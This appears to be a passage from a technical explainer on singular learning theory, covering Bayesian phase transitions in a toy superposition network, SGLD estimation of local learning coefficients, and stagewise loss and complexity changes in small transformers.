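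The critical sample size depends heavily on the loss gap. If B's loss were lower by 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the critical sample size would be about 670,000. If B had both the lower loss and the lower learning coefficient, the posterior would favour it at every sample size, ignoring constants.

The posterior switches from A to B over a narrow range of sample sizes. In the example, the odds are about 10 to 1 for A at 3,900 examples and about 10 to 1 for B at 4,430. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with regular models, where more data only narrows a bell-shaped posterior around one point. In a singular model, the posterior can jump to a different part of the parameter space, which is called a Bayesian phase transition. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats the posterior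 near the critical sample size as a mixture of two distributions, one for each region.

The posterior skips some regions as data grows. Chen and colleagues show that, if we ignore the constants, a posterior that moves from A to B and later from B to C must save less loss per unit of learning coefficient in the second move than in the first. If moving from A to B would save less loss per unit than moving directly from A to C, the posterior skips B.

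Murfet and Troiani point out that at small to moderate *n*, a program that fails on some inputs may hold more posterior weight than a correct program if it fits well on average and has a small learning coefficient. The correct program holds more weight once the data include enough examples of the failures.

A setting that memorises the sample matches the general one only on that sample. Fresh data would immediately rule out that particular setting because of its loss, whatever its learning coefficient.

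### What the constants and the prior can do

The terms left out of the examples above can change which solution the posterior favours at realistic sample sizes. For example, if the prior density at B, the accurate solution, is 100 times lower than at A, this adds log 100 = 4.6 to B's free energy and raises the critical sample size by 12%, from about 4,170 to 4,690.

When two solutions have equal loss, the prior can matter much more, because the log odds in favour of the one with the lower learning coefficient λ grow only in proportion to log *n*. With a gap of 2 in λ, the odds grow like *n*², so ten examples cancel a hundredfold prior disadvantage. With a gap of 1/2, they grow only like √*n*, and it takes 10,000 examples. Until then, the posterior favours the solution with the higher λ. The switch is also a Bayesian phase transition, in which complexity falls while the loss stays the same.

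Multiplicity has a smaller effect. If one solution has *m* = 2 and another has *m* = 1, the odds in favour of the first increase by a factor of log *n*, which is 6.9 at 1,000 examples. Murfet and Troiani expect some of these lower-order terms to matter significantly when the solutions are programs, and they call the emphasis on λ a starting point for the theory.

The sample size at which the posterior switches from A to B also depends on which examples are drawn. Suppose the difference in loss between A and B varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 4,168 examples, B's total loss is lower than A's by 41.7 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 between samples. This variation could move the switch earlier or later by roughly 700 examples. An experiment therefore needs several data sets at each sample size, and ideally a model whose learning coefficients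 are known exactly.

### A network whose solutions are polygons

Chen and colleagues found such a model in a small network that Elhage and colleagues had devised in 2022 to study superposition, the way a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The input is a list of six numbers, of which exactly one is non-zero. Its position is random, and its size is uniform between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into two numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

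$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b).$$

Here *W* is a 2 × 6 matrix and *b* is a list of six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. The loss is the squared reconstruction error.

Each of the six features has a column of *W*, which is an arrow in the plane. When feature *i* is active, the output for feature *j* depends on the dot product of their arrows. If the arrows are at least 90 degrees apart, the product is zero or negative, and a ReLU with a bias of zero or below removes it. Four arrows at right angles therefore reproduce four features perfectly and lose the other two. With more arrows, the network loses fewer features but has more interference between neighbours, which it can reduce with negative biases.

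Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. In the five-sided solution, five arrows of length 1.17 form a regular pentagon. An input of 1 on one feature produces an output of about 1.09 for that feature and 0.14 for each of its two neighbours. The network does not represent the sixth feature, which accounts for 0.056 of the total loss of 0.069. The six-sided solution represents every feature, with arrows of length 1.32 and a strong negative bias on each output. The output for each neighbour is higher, at about 0.25, but the total loss is lower.

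Each learning coefficient is half the number of directions that raise the loss, as it was for the linear network of exactly the right width. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so both solutions have at least one free direction. The five-sided solution has three more, because its unused sixth arrow can move in the plane as long as it stays short, and that arrow's bias can take any sufficiently negative value. This leaves 14 of the 18 directions that raise the loss, so λ = 7. The six-sided solution has only the rotation, so 17 directions raise the loss and λ = 8.5.

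A variant of the five-sided solution sets the sixth bias to 1/12, so the network's sixth output is always that feature's average value. This lowers the loss slightly, but it fixes the bias and forces the sixth arrow to zero, which raises λ to 8.5.

| Solution | λ | Loss | Prior cost, ½‖*w*‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sided | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| Five-sided with a guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
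| Six-sided | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The last column comes from the prior that Chen and colleagues chose, a standard Gaussian on every parameter. Its density falls as the squared length of the parameter vector grows, so the longer arrows and larger biases of the six-sided solution make it about 16 times less probable before any data is seen.

### Where the posterior switched

Going from the five-sided to the six-sided solution, the loss falls by 0.02055 and λ rises by 1.5. These two terms alone put the critical sample size at about 445. Chen and colleagues also include the prior, which adds 2.75 to the free energy of the six-sided solution. The equation becomes

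$$-0.02055\,n + 1.5\log n + 2.75 = 0,$$

and its solution is *n* ≈ 601. The prior therefore delays the switch by about 155 examples. A Gaussian prior with half the standard deviation would quadruple the prior term to 11 and move the predicted switch to about 1,040.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its probability. At each sample size they generated ten data sets, ran six chains on each, and kept 3,000 parameter settings per data set. They classified every setting by the number of corners in the outline of its arrows and the number of positive biases.

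The dominant solution changed from five-sided to six-sided between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted 601. The regions around both solutions hold substantial posterior weight near the switch. The formula gives odds of about 9 to 1 for the five-sided solution at 475 examples and about 10 to 1 for the six-sided one at 730.

The result supports the difference of 1.5 between the learning coefficients. BIC penalises both solutions equally, so it would put the switch at about 134 examples if the prior term stayed the same. The agreement with the predicted 601 is less precise evidence, because Chen and colleagues concede that the constant terms are not well understood and assume that the prior contributes most to them. Each unit of free energy added to the constants would move the predicted switch by about 55 examples, so an error of one or two units would still leave the prediction near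 the observed range.

The paper also scales the loss inconsistently. Its model definition makes the log loss half the squared error, but its loss values are the full squared error. Halving them would put the predicted switch near 1,300. The observed range matches the full values, which suggests that the sampler also used the full squared error, but the description of the sampling refers to the halved form.

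Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison with fewer features. With four features, the four-sided solution has zero loss, and it dominated at every sample size, as the theory predicts. With five features, the posterior moved from the four-sided to the five-sided solution as the sample size grew. A variant of the four-sided solution with a guess for the missing feature never dominated, as the theory also predicts, even though it had lower loss than the plain version.

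The comparison is less reliable for the smallest and largest datasets. Below about 400 examples, the posterior spreads out and many sampled settings lie far from any known solution, which makes the classification unreliable. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the agreement there. At 4,000 examples, the sampler failed. Most chains started near the five-sided solution with a guess and rarely left it, so the proportions reflected the starting points instead of the posterior. The formula implies that nearly all the samples would have been six-sided if the chains had mixed properly.

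### What SGD did in the same network

Chen and colleagues kept the sample size fixed in their SGD experiments. They first trained the network on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, for 4,500 passes through the data, starting near a four-sided solution so that training would visit solutions with high loss. In a second experiment, they began 400 runs from parameter settings sampled from the posterior at *n* = 100.

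In both experiments the loss stayed on long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and the plateaus were at the loss values of the solutions that Chen and colleagues had classified. A dynamical transition is a move from one of these solutions to another during training. In one run, training went from one variant of the four-sided solution to another and then to the five-sided solution. Some runs continued to the five-sided solution with a guess for the sixth feature. Only a minority of the 30 random seeds in the first experiment showed any transition.

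They also estimated the local learning coefficient along each run by sampling around the current parameters. The estimate rose at each transition as the loss fell, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Some very flat solutions got negative estimates, although a true learning coefficient cannot be negative. Adjusting the sampler's settings fixed this, and the estimates were in the right order even without the correction.

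A method that descends the loss is expected to lower it, so the rise in complexity is the informative part. But this network's known solutions with lower loss generally have higher learning coefficients, so almost any path to lower loss would also increase complexity. A network with a solution both simpler and more accurate than its starting point would be a harder test.

Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis to connect transitions during training with Bayesian phase transitions. It holds that whenever training passes from one solution to another, a Bayesian phase transition, called the antecedent, occurs between the same two solutions at some sample size. Since training lowers the loss, this critical sample size exists only if the learning coefficient λ rises, ignoring constant terms. A move to a solution with both lower loss and lower λ would have no antecedent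 unless the constant terms produced one.

They then checked the observed transitions against the free energy formula with the prior term included. For the move from a four-sided variant to the five-sided solution, the formula gives a critical sample size of about 380, compared with 327 without the prior term. All the transitions appear to have antecedents, except possibly two between variants of the four-sided solution, for which the analysis was inconclusive. Those two would occur at very small *n*, where slight changes in the constants or estimated learning coefficients determine whether the free energies cross.

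The hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions that have no counterpart in training. Chen and colleagues found that the posterior switches from the five-sided to the six-sided solution, but they never saw SGD make that switch, even though their formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the six-sided solution at the 1,000 examples used for training. They suggest that SGD may make the switch with a low probability per step, and that a Bayesian transition can lack a counterpart in training when the two regions of parameter space are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier.

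SGD also moved from the plain five-sided solution to the version with a guess for the sixth feature, although by the same formula the plain solution is about 30 times more probable at 1,000 examples. The free energies of these two solutions cross only near 1,600 examples. By then the six-sided solution is more than a hundred million times more probable than either, so the posterior as a whole never passes through this transition. The crossing still counts as an antecedent because Chen and colleagues require only that the two solutions swap places in the ranking, even if a third holds nearly all the weight.

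The hypothesis concerns the order in which solutions replace one another and does not specify which solution a run ends at. Related work on linear networks describes training that moves between saddle points of increasing complexity, without referring to a posterior. A stepwise rise in complexity alone therefore cannot establish that Bayesian selection is the cause.

Elliott and colleagues later found opposing staircases in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They extended the free energy formula to this setting by replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Their agent had to find cheese in a small grid, and in about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was.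 Regret fell at each change while the estimated local learning coefficient rose.

The hypothesis also doesn't predict when a transition will happen during training, because critical sample sizes are measured in examples rather than training steps. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 60 toy models of superposition for 4,500 iterations each to test whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. The fitted line sloped upwards with one method of detecting transitions and downwards with a cruder one, and Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive.

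## How is the learning coefficient measured in a real network?

As of 2024, Furman and Lau knew of no exact learning coefficient for any deep nonlinear network, so researchers estimate the coefficient, λ, numerically. The standard method, from Lau and colleagues, moves the trained parameters around at random, favoring low loss, and records how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means that many nearby settings are nearly as good, so λ is low.

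### From a rise in loss to a number

The method rests on the integral behind Watanabe's expansion. With *t* in place of *n*, its negative logarithm grows like λ log *t*, with slope λ/*t*. Differentiating the integral directly shows that this slope is also the average excess loss over settings drawn with probability proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-tK(w)}$. Therefore

$$t \cdot \mathbb{E}[K(w)] \approx \lambda.$$

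Watanabe sets *t* = *n*β, where β = 1/log *n* is the inverse temperature. Setting β = 1 would give the ordinary posterior. The lower value lets the sampler reach parameter settings with an excess loss of order (log *n*)/*n* instead of 1/*n*. At this higher loss, random differences between training loss and population loss matter less.

To measure λ around one trained setting *w*\*, Lau and colleagues add a tether, a penalty that grows with the distance from *w*\*. The target distribution is

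$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where γ is the tether's strength. They sample from it with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on random batches with added Gaussian noise. The sampler starts at *w*\* and repeats the step

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla\tilde{L}_k(w_k) + \gamma(w_k - w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_k,$$

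where ε is the step size, $\tilde{L}_k$ is the loss on a batch, and $\xi_k$ is fresh noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The noise spreads the parameters out, while the loss gradient and the tether pull them back. After discarding the early steps, the user averages the loss over the rest of the chain and computes

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left[\overline{L_n(w_k)} - L_n(w^*)\right].$$

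Suppose a network with 80 parameters has 10,000 training examples, so log *n* = 9.21 and *n*β = 1,086. Its training loss is 0.0200 at *w*\* and averages 0.0435 along the chain. The estimate of λ is 1,086 × (0.0435 − 0.0200) = 25.5. If the loss curved upwards in all 80 directions, λ would be 40 and the average loss would be about 0.0568.

An error of 0.001 in either loss moves this estimate by 1.1. With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,400 and the same error moves it by 72. Even a perfect sampler leaves error, because the expansion that Lau and colleagues give contains a random term that can shift the estimate by roughly √(λ/(2 log *n*)), or about 1.2 in the example. A hundred times more data would reduce that only to about 1.0.

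### What the user has to choose

Elliott and colleagues note that the estimate depends on *n* and β only through their product, so in practice *n*β is another setting to choose. In one language-model experiment, Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log 100, although the model had trained on about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important choice. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the chain becomes unstable and the estimate is too high, or the run ends in a numerical error. As a check, they compute how often a sampler that rejects inaccurate steps would have accepted the steps taken, and they aim for 90–95%. They write that users should increase the step size when acceptance is below that range, but this is backwards, because low acceptance means the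 steps are too large.

A finite step size causes some bias even in a stable chain. Elliott and colleagues list the size of this bias as an open problem for SGLD in general, but for a quadratic loss it has an exact formula. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tested a one-parameter model with λ = 0.5. The estimate was 0.528 at one step size and 0.555 at double that size, close to the formula's predictions.

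The effect of the tether is also easy to work out for a quadratic loss. A direction in which the loss rises as ½*hx*² should add ½ to λ, but with a tether it adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}.$$

With *n*β = 1,086 and γ = 1, a direction of curvature 0.1 adds 0.495 to the estimate, close to the maximum of 0.5, and one of curvature 0.001 adds 0.26. At γ = 100, they add only 0.26 and 0.005. A strong tether therefore makes the estimate leave out most of the contribution from gently curved directions. If the tether is too weak, the chain may move to a region with lower loss than *w*\*, which makes the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues recommend γ between 1 and 10 for difficult cases, although they used 100 in some experiments.

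The chain has to run until the loss stops rising, and even a slow upward drift can mean that the learning coefficient is seriously underestimated. In their largest tests, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%. On a digit-recognition network with 1.9 million parameters, they ran only 400 steps, with ε = 0.00001 and γ = 100. With these settings, the variance along a nearly flat direction reaches only about a third of its final value. The estimates of around 1,000 for that network are therefore probably too low, though the error matters less when comparing networks sampled in the same way.

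Smaller batches make each step noisier but require less computation. Furman and Lau compared SGLD on batches of 32 with a sampler that uses the whole dataset, on a small ReLU network with 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates agreed at every dataset size, so batching did little harm. But this agreement doesn't show that the estimate equals λ, because both samplers use the same formula and the same term to stay near the trained weights.

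Rescaling a ReLU network's weights leaves λ unchanged. Furman and Lau found that the estimate of λ also stayed constant when they rescaled two layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. They adjusted each layer's step size by hand, using the known factor, because the steps would otherwise have had to be prohibitively small.

### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row, are the main test case because Aoyagi derived their learning coefficients exactly in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks in each class. The estimates tracked the theoretical values over the whole range. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but don't give a summary figure. Some sampling chains diverged because all networks in a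 class shared the same sampler settings.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) pointed out a flaw in the comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest local value among all exact solutions, but Lau and colleagues ran the estimator at randomly chosen solutions, where the local value can be higher. For example, in the linear network of width four described earlier, the local value was 26 at one solution and 25.5 at another.

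To compare five samplers, Hitchcock and Hoogland generated solutions whose local learning coefficient (λ) they could calculate exactly. Some were "special" solutions, which have the lowest λ in their network, in models of up to 100 million parameters. Others were arbitrary, or "generic", solutions in models of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation for these takes too much computation in larger models.

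At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two variants that adapt the step for each parameter were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and gave less scattered estimates. One of them, RMSProp-SGLD, divides each step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer it because its errors are easy to notice. When the step is too large, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of *d*/2 by orders of magnitude, while plain SGLD can return a plausible wrong number. In their tests on a small language model, RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent estimates over training and plain SGLD did not, but there was no true value to compare them with.

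Plain SGLD estimated λ accurately at generic solutions but underestimated it at special ones, whereas the adaptive samplers overestimated it at generic ones. Either error can exaggerate the difference in λ between two solutions.

Many applications need only the order of the λ values. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also counted how often two estimates were in the same order as the true values, and the adaptive samplers did better again. But predicting a critical sample size requires the actual difference in λ. Lakkapragada trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a bottleneck of width *r*, for which the theory gives λ = 100*r* − 0.5*r*². The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3*r* − 0.429*r*². The curve has the right shape, but both coefficients are about 13–14% too small.

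In the earlier example, the two solutions' losses differ by 0.01 and their learning coefficients differ by 5. Underestimating the difference in learning coefficients by 13% would lower the predicted critical sample size from about 4,170 to about 3,560.

No theorem guarantees that these samplers work. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. In a deep linear network with *N* layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2*N*, which violates this assumption whenever there are at least two layers. Earlier work proved that the basic Langevin method diverges under such growth. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the success of short, local chains as an unexplained empirical fact. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the tethered distribution yields the local learning coefficient for suitable γ.

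Deep linear networks are only one kind of singular model. Furman and Lau say that testing the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks will require substantial new mathematics.

### Away from a minimum

The definition of λ(*w*\*) requires *w*\* to be a local minimum of the population loss. But researchers often apply the estimator to networks in the middle of training, when the gradient may not be zero or the network may be near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions.

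Cai works out what happens on a pure slope. If the loss near *w*\* is a straight ramp with gradient *g*, the sampler drifts downhill until the tether stops it, and the estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

With *n*β = 1,086, a gradient of length 0.01 and γ = 1, this is −118. Raising γ to 10 changes it to −11.8. The number depends on the gradient and the tether strength γ, and it contains no information about volume.

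At a saddle, directions in which the loss rises add to the estimate and directions in which it falls subtract from it, so a positive estimate near a saddle can be the sum of positive and negative contributions. If a downward direction has curvature −*h* and *n*β*h* exceeds γ, the pull toward the starting point is too weak to hold the sampler, and it moves away to a region of lower loss. How the theory should treat saddles is an open problem.

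Cai trained five small networks on handwritten digits and applied the usual estimator throughout training. The average estimate rose from −3,161 after the first pass through the data to 253 after the fortieth and 373 after the hundredth, turning positive between the eighth and ninth. Cai then replaced the baseline $L_n(w^*)$ with the lowest loss found along the chain, and the estimates fell from 235 after the first pass to 117 after the fortieth and 91 after the hundredth. The choice of baseline determined whether complexity appeared to rise or fall during training.

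Another method, which Cai credits to a 2019 paper by Imai, needs no baseline. The average excess loss falls as λ/*t*, so the variance of the loss is λ/*t*², and multiplying that variance by *t*² gives λ. But batch noise adds to the variance, and on a toy problem with λ = 0.5, the uncorrected method returned 6.8. Cai's estimator, SIVE, evaluates each sampled setting of the weights on several batches, measures the noise from how much the losses differ between batches, and subtracts it. This lowered the estimate to 0.58.

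On the digit networks, the uncorrected variance fell from 801 to 559 between the fortieth and hundredth passes, while SIVE rose from 180 to 228. Noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected figure at the fortieth pass. SIVE does not solve the problem with slopes, because a straight ramp also produces a positive variance, equal in size to the negative estimate above. Cai presents SIVE as a training diagnostic that depends on the strength of the tether, and tested it on only one network design.

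Furman and Lau avoided the problem by replacing the correct answers with the network's own current outputs at each point in training, which makes its current parameters an exact minimum of the loss. In linear networks, whose training moves between saddles as the rank of the learned matrix grows, the estimate rose each time the loss dropped. This estimate measures how complex the network's current function is to implement, as if that were the true function, and does not describe the loss surface that training is descending.

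### Training loss in place of population loss

The estimator uses the training loss, usually on the same examples that the network trained on, while λ describes the population loss. In a regular model, this difference does no harm if the estimate is taken at the best fit to the sample, $\hat{w}$. For example, suppose a regular model has 100 parameters and 10,000 training examples and contains the true distribution. Ignoring the tether, the estimate at $\hat{w}$ is exactly 50, the correct value. At the population optimum, the estimate would average 44.6, because the training loss there is slightly higher than at $\hat{w}$. In a singular model, the effects of using the training loss may not cancel exactly, even at $\hat{w}$.

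Lau and colleagues ran the estimator on linear networks trained with SGD and found no loss of accuracy from using the same data for training and estimation. But their training labels contained no noise, and there were far more examples than input dimensions. A linear network that fits such data perfectly has also found the population optimum, so the test could not have revealed an effect of overfitting.

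The difference is clearest when a model has more parameters than examples. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 points and got estimates below half the number of coefficients. A likely cause is that 500 points can constrain at most 500 directions. The training loss is flat in the others, so even an exact sampler could not return an estimate above 250. High powers of inputs smaller than 1 also barely affect the output, so in many of those 500 directions the loss curves too little, compared with the tether, to add much to the estimate. Lakkapragada suggested instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular, but that cannot be the reason, because two different polynomials differ on every interval.

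A network that has memorised part of an addition table is at or near a minimum of the training loss but far from any minimum of the population loss, so the theoretical λ(*w*\*) is not defined at its parameters. An estimate from the training pairs still indicates how precisely those parameters must be set to keep the memorised answers.

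## What happens to loss and complexity as small transformers train?

In the toy model of superposition, each sudden drop in loss during training came with a rise in the estimated local learning coefficient. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on two transformers, the larger with 3.4 million parameters, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They divided the two training runs into ten stages in total, and the loss fell in every stage. The estimate rose in seven stages and fell in the other three, where the network became more accurate and apparently simpler at the same time.

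### The two networks

The first network is a language model with 3,355,016 parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Attention heads pass information from earlier tokens in a text to later ones. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token, using about 5 billion tokens of varied text. Each of the 50,000 training steps used 100 new passages of 1,024 tokens.

The second network has 51,717 parameters and was trained on small regression problems. Each problem is a sequence with its own hidden list *t* of four random numbers. The network sees eight inputs *x*, also lists of four numbers, and has to predict *y* = *t*·*x* plus some noise for each one. After each prediction, it receives the true *y*. Because *t* changes from sequence to sequence, the network has to work it out from the earlier pairs instead of storing it in the weights. Learning from the input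 in this way is called in-context learning. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with 256 new sequences at each step.

Hoogland and colleagues ran the SGLD estimator on copies of both networks saved throughout training. For the language model they used 20 chains of 200 steps, with *n*β set to 100/log 100, or about 21.7, and a tether of strength 100. At those settings, a direction in parameter space adds more than half of its full contribution of 1/2 only if the curvature of the loss along it exceeds about 4.6, so the estimate counts mostly the steepest directions. The estimate rose by about 58 over the run, while *d*/2 for this network is 1.7 million, so its changes are more informative than its level. The measurements took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about six hours for training the model.

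### Dividing training into stages

By analogy with Bayesian phase transitions, Hoogland and colleagues expected the estimate to level off briefly whenever training was near a solution, and they used these plateaus as the boundaries between stages. To find the plateaus, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and marked the points where its slope against the logarithm of the step number was close to zero.

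This procedure needs no human judgement once its settings are chosen, but the boundaries depend on those settings: the spacing of the saved networks, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic scale and the tolerance for "close to zero". A peak or trough in the curve always gives a boundary, because the slope changes sign there. A shelf between two rises or two falls gives a boundary only if the slope comes within the tolerance of zero. Four of the eight boundaries in the two runs are shelves.

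When Hoogland and colleagues trained each network from five different random starts, all five stages of the regression network and the first four stages of the language model appeared in every run. The language model's last stage split further in three of its runs.

### The language model

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimate | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
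| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer strings, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

A network that knows only bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens, predicts the next token from the current one, for example "le" after "strugg". Hoogland and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the bigram frequencies in its training data. The two were closest around step 900, when the gap was only 0.3 above the minimum a perfect bigram predictor would reach.

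Until then, the network made almost no use of its positional embedding, the parameters that encode each token's position in the passage. Setting these to zero had a negligible effect on the loss before step 900 and raised it afterwards. During LM2 the network also became much better at completing common strings of three or four tokens, such as "Linux", which its tokenizer splits into "L", "in" and "ux".

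In LM3 and LM4 the network built an induction circuit, which lets it continue a sequence seen earlier in the same passage. Olsson and colleagues described this mechanism in 2022. Suppose the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer records at the position of "urs" that "D" came just before it. When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the earlier "urs" and makes "urs" the likely next token.

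Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token during LM3 and LM4, and two second-layer heads acquired the induction pattern during LM4. The network's loss late in a passage dropped relative to its loss early in the passage, as one would expect if it was reusing earlier text. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had already started to read from and write to shared internal channels in LM2, when neither their attention patterns nor the network's output showed any sign of induction.

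Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LM5, even though the loss fell almost twice as much as in LM3. Either the network learned many small things in those 33,000 steps, or their measures did not cover what it learned.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model. Like the two-layer model, it matched bigrams most closely at step 900, when it also began to use positions and longer strings. But its estimated coefficient had been falling since about step 400, whereas the two-layer model's had been rising. The researchers did not closely investigate why the estimates moved in opposite directions.

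### The regression network

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best prediction without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Weights collapse, less robust to large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spreads to earlier layers |
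| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

The hidden numbers *t* average to zero across sequences, so a network that ignores the earlier pairs does best by always predicting zero. The network's predictions shrank towards zero during LR1. Always predicting zero gives an expected squared error of 4.125, of which 4 comes from the variation in *t*·*x* and 0.125 from the noise.

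During LR2 the network learned to infer *t* from the sequence, which cut that error by more than half. At first its predictions improved at early positions in the sequence but got worse at later ones, where in-context learning settled only around step 23,000. The complexity curve rises throughout this period, so the method records a single stage.

In LR3 and LR4 the estimate fell by 56 in total, more than a third of what it had gained in LR2. Hoogland and colleagues traced part of the fall to layer normalisation, which rescales internal signals and then multiplies each channel by a learned weight. In the final layer normalisation, just before the output, a large fraction of these weights dropped to zero, so the prediction depended on only a handful of channels. Parameters that process the other channels have almost no effect on the output, so they can take nearly any value. Each parameter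 that becomes completely free lowers λ by 1/2, so freeing about 88 of the 51,717 parameters would account for the whole fall in LR4.

Because the training included no weight decay, Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the optimiser or the architecture itself favours such a simplification. They do not claim that the collapse explains the fall in the estimate, partly because λ drops only if the weights become exactly zero, and the weights in some of the earlier layers only became small. There may also be other causes they did not find.

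After stages LR3 and LR4, the network had a lower complexity estimate and did better on typical sequences, but it did worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the loss, using the largest eigenvalues and the trace of the Hessian, to check whether a simpler measure would have found the same stages. The curvature revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. It decreased from about step 20,000, while the estimated learning coefficient kept rising until step 40,000.

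### When loss and complexity fall together

Suppose the networks at the start and end of a stage are both near solutions, so the free energy formula applies to each. In LM1, the later solution has lower loss and higher λ, so the two have a critical sample size. In LM3, LR3 and LR4, the later solution has both lower loss and lower λ, so there is no critical sample size, ignoring constants.

A Bayesian learner would therefore have had no reason to favor the earlier solution. Hoogland and colleagues make the same point about the collapsing weights and suggest that the detour comes from a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. They note that the theory of linear networks, which predicts that solutions grow steadily more complex during training, does not explain these stages either.

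The three stages lower the free energy, but so does any change that lowers the loss without raising λ. Since none of the stages trades loss against complexity, they cannot test whether training makes that tradeoff as the formula predicts.

The loss changed by only 0.05 during LR4, but for a Bayesian learner with this much data, the solutions before and after the change are far from equal in loss. The stage therefore can't be explained by the posterior favouring the lower λ when losses are equal. By the start of LR4 the network had trained on 32 million sequences, and a gap of 0.05 over that many examples amounts to 1.6 million in total loss. The fall of 44.1 in the estimate of λ, multiplied by log *n*, is about 760. This comparison treats the squared error as the log loss and each sequence as a single example, and both simplifications understate the loss term.

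The fall in the estimate also has to reflect a real change in volume. In the regression network, repeated estimates with different random noise had a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the drops of 12.3 and 44.1 are too large to be sampling error. The drop of 1.57 in LM3 is more doubtful, because a slope in the loss also lowers the estimate. With the language model's settings, a gradient whose length grew from 0 to about 0.6 would lower the estimate by that much without any change in volume. However, LM3 appeared in all five training runs. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may reflect an interaction between heads, but they leave the question open.

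Hoogland and colleagues are also surprised that the method works far from a local minimum. They speculate that the estimate may describe a different loss function, one with a critical point at the current parameters.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, develop a related explanation for models of text. They break the statistics of a language into patterns of decreasing strength, called modes, and prove under certain assumptions that the estimate barely responds to modes below some threshold. In effect, the estimate describes the loss on a simplified language that contains only the stronger modes. A network that has learned only these modes can be close to a minimum for the simplified language even though it is far from one for the real language. β determines how much detail the simplified language keeps, so estimates made at different values of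 β may describe different simplified languages.

### Measuring single heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures the complexity of individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model, because a single complexity value for the whole network cannot show which part changed.

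They refined the coefficient in two ways. The weight-refined version lets only one component's weights vary and holds all other parameters at their trained values. In the two-layer model, one head has 32,768 weights, about 1% of the total. The data-refined version measures the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the whole training distribution, so it can indicate how precisely the network's parameters must be set for that data. The two restrictions can be combined.

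The weight-refined curves of the different heads looked alike at the start of training but later diverged, and Wang and colleagues found distinctive curves for different types of head. They used the data-refined version to study how heads specialise, hypothesising that structure in the data causes the specialisation.

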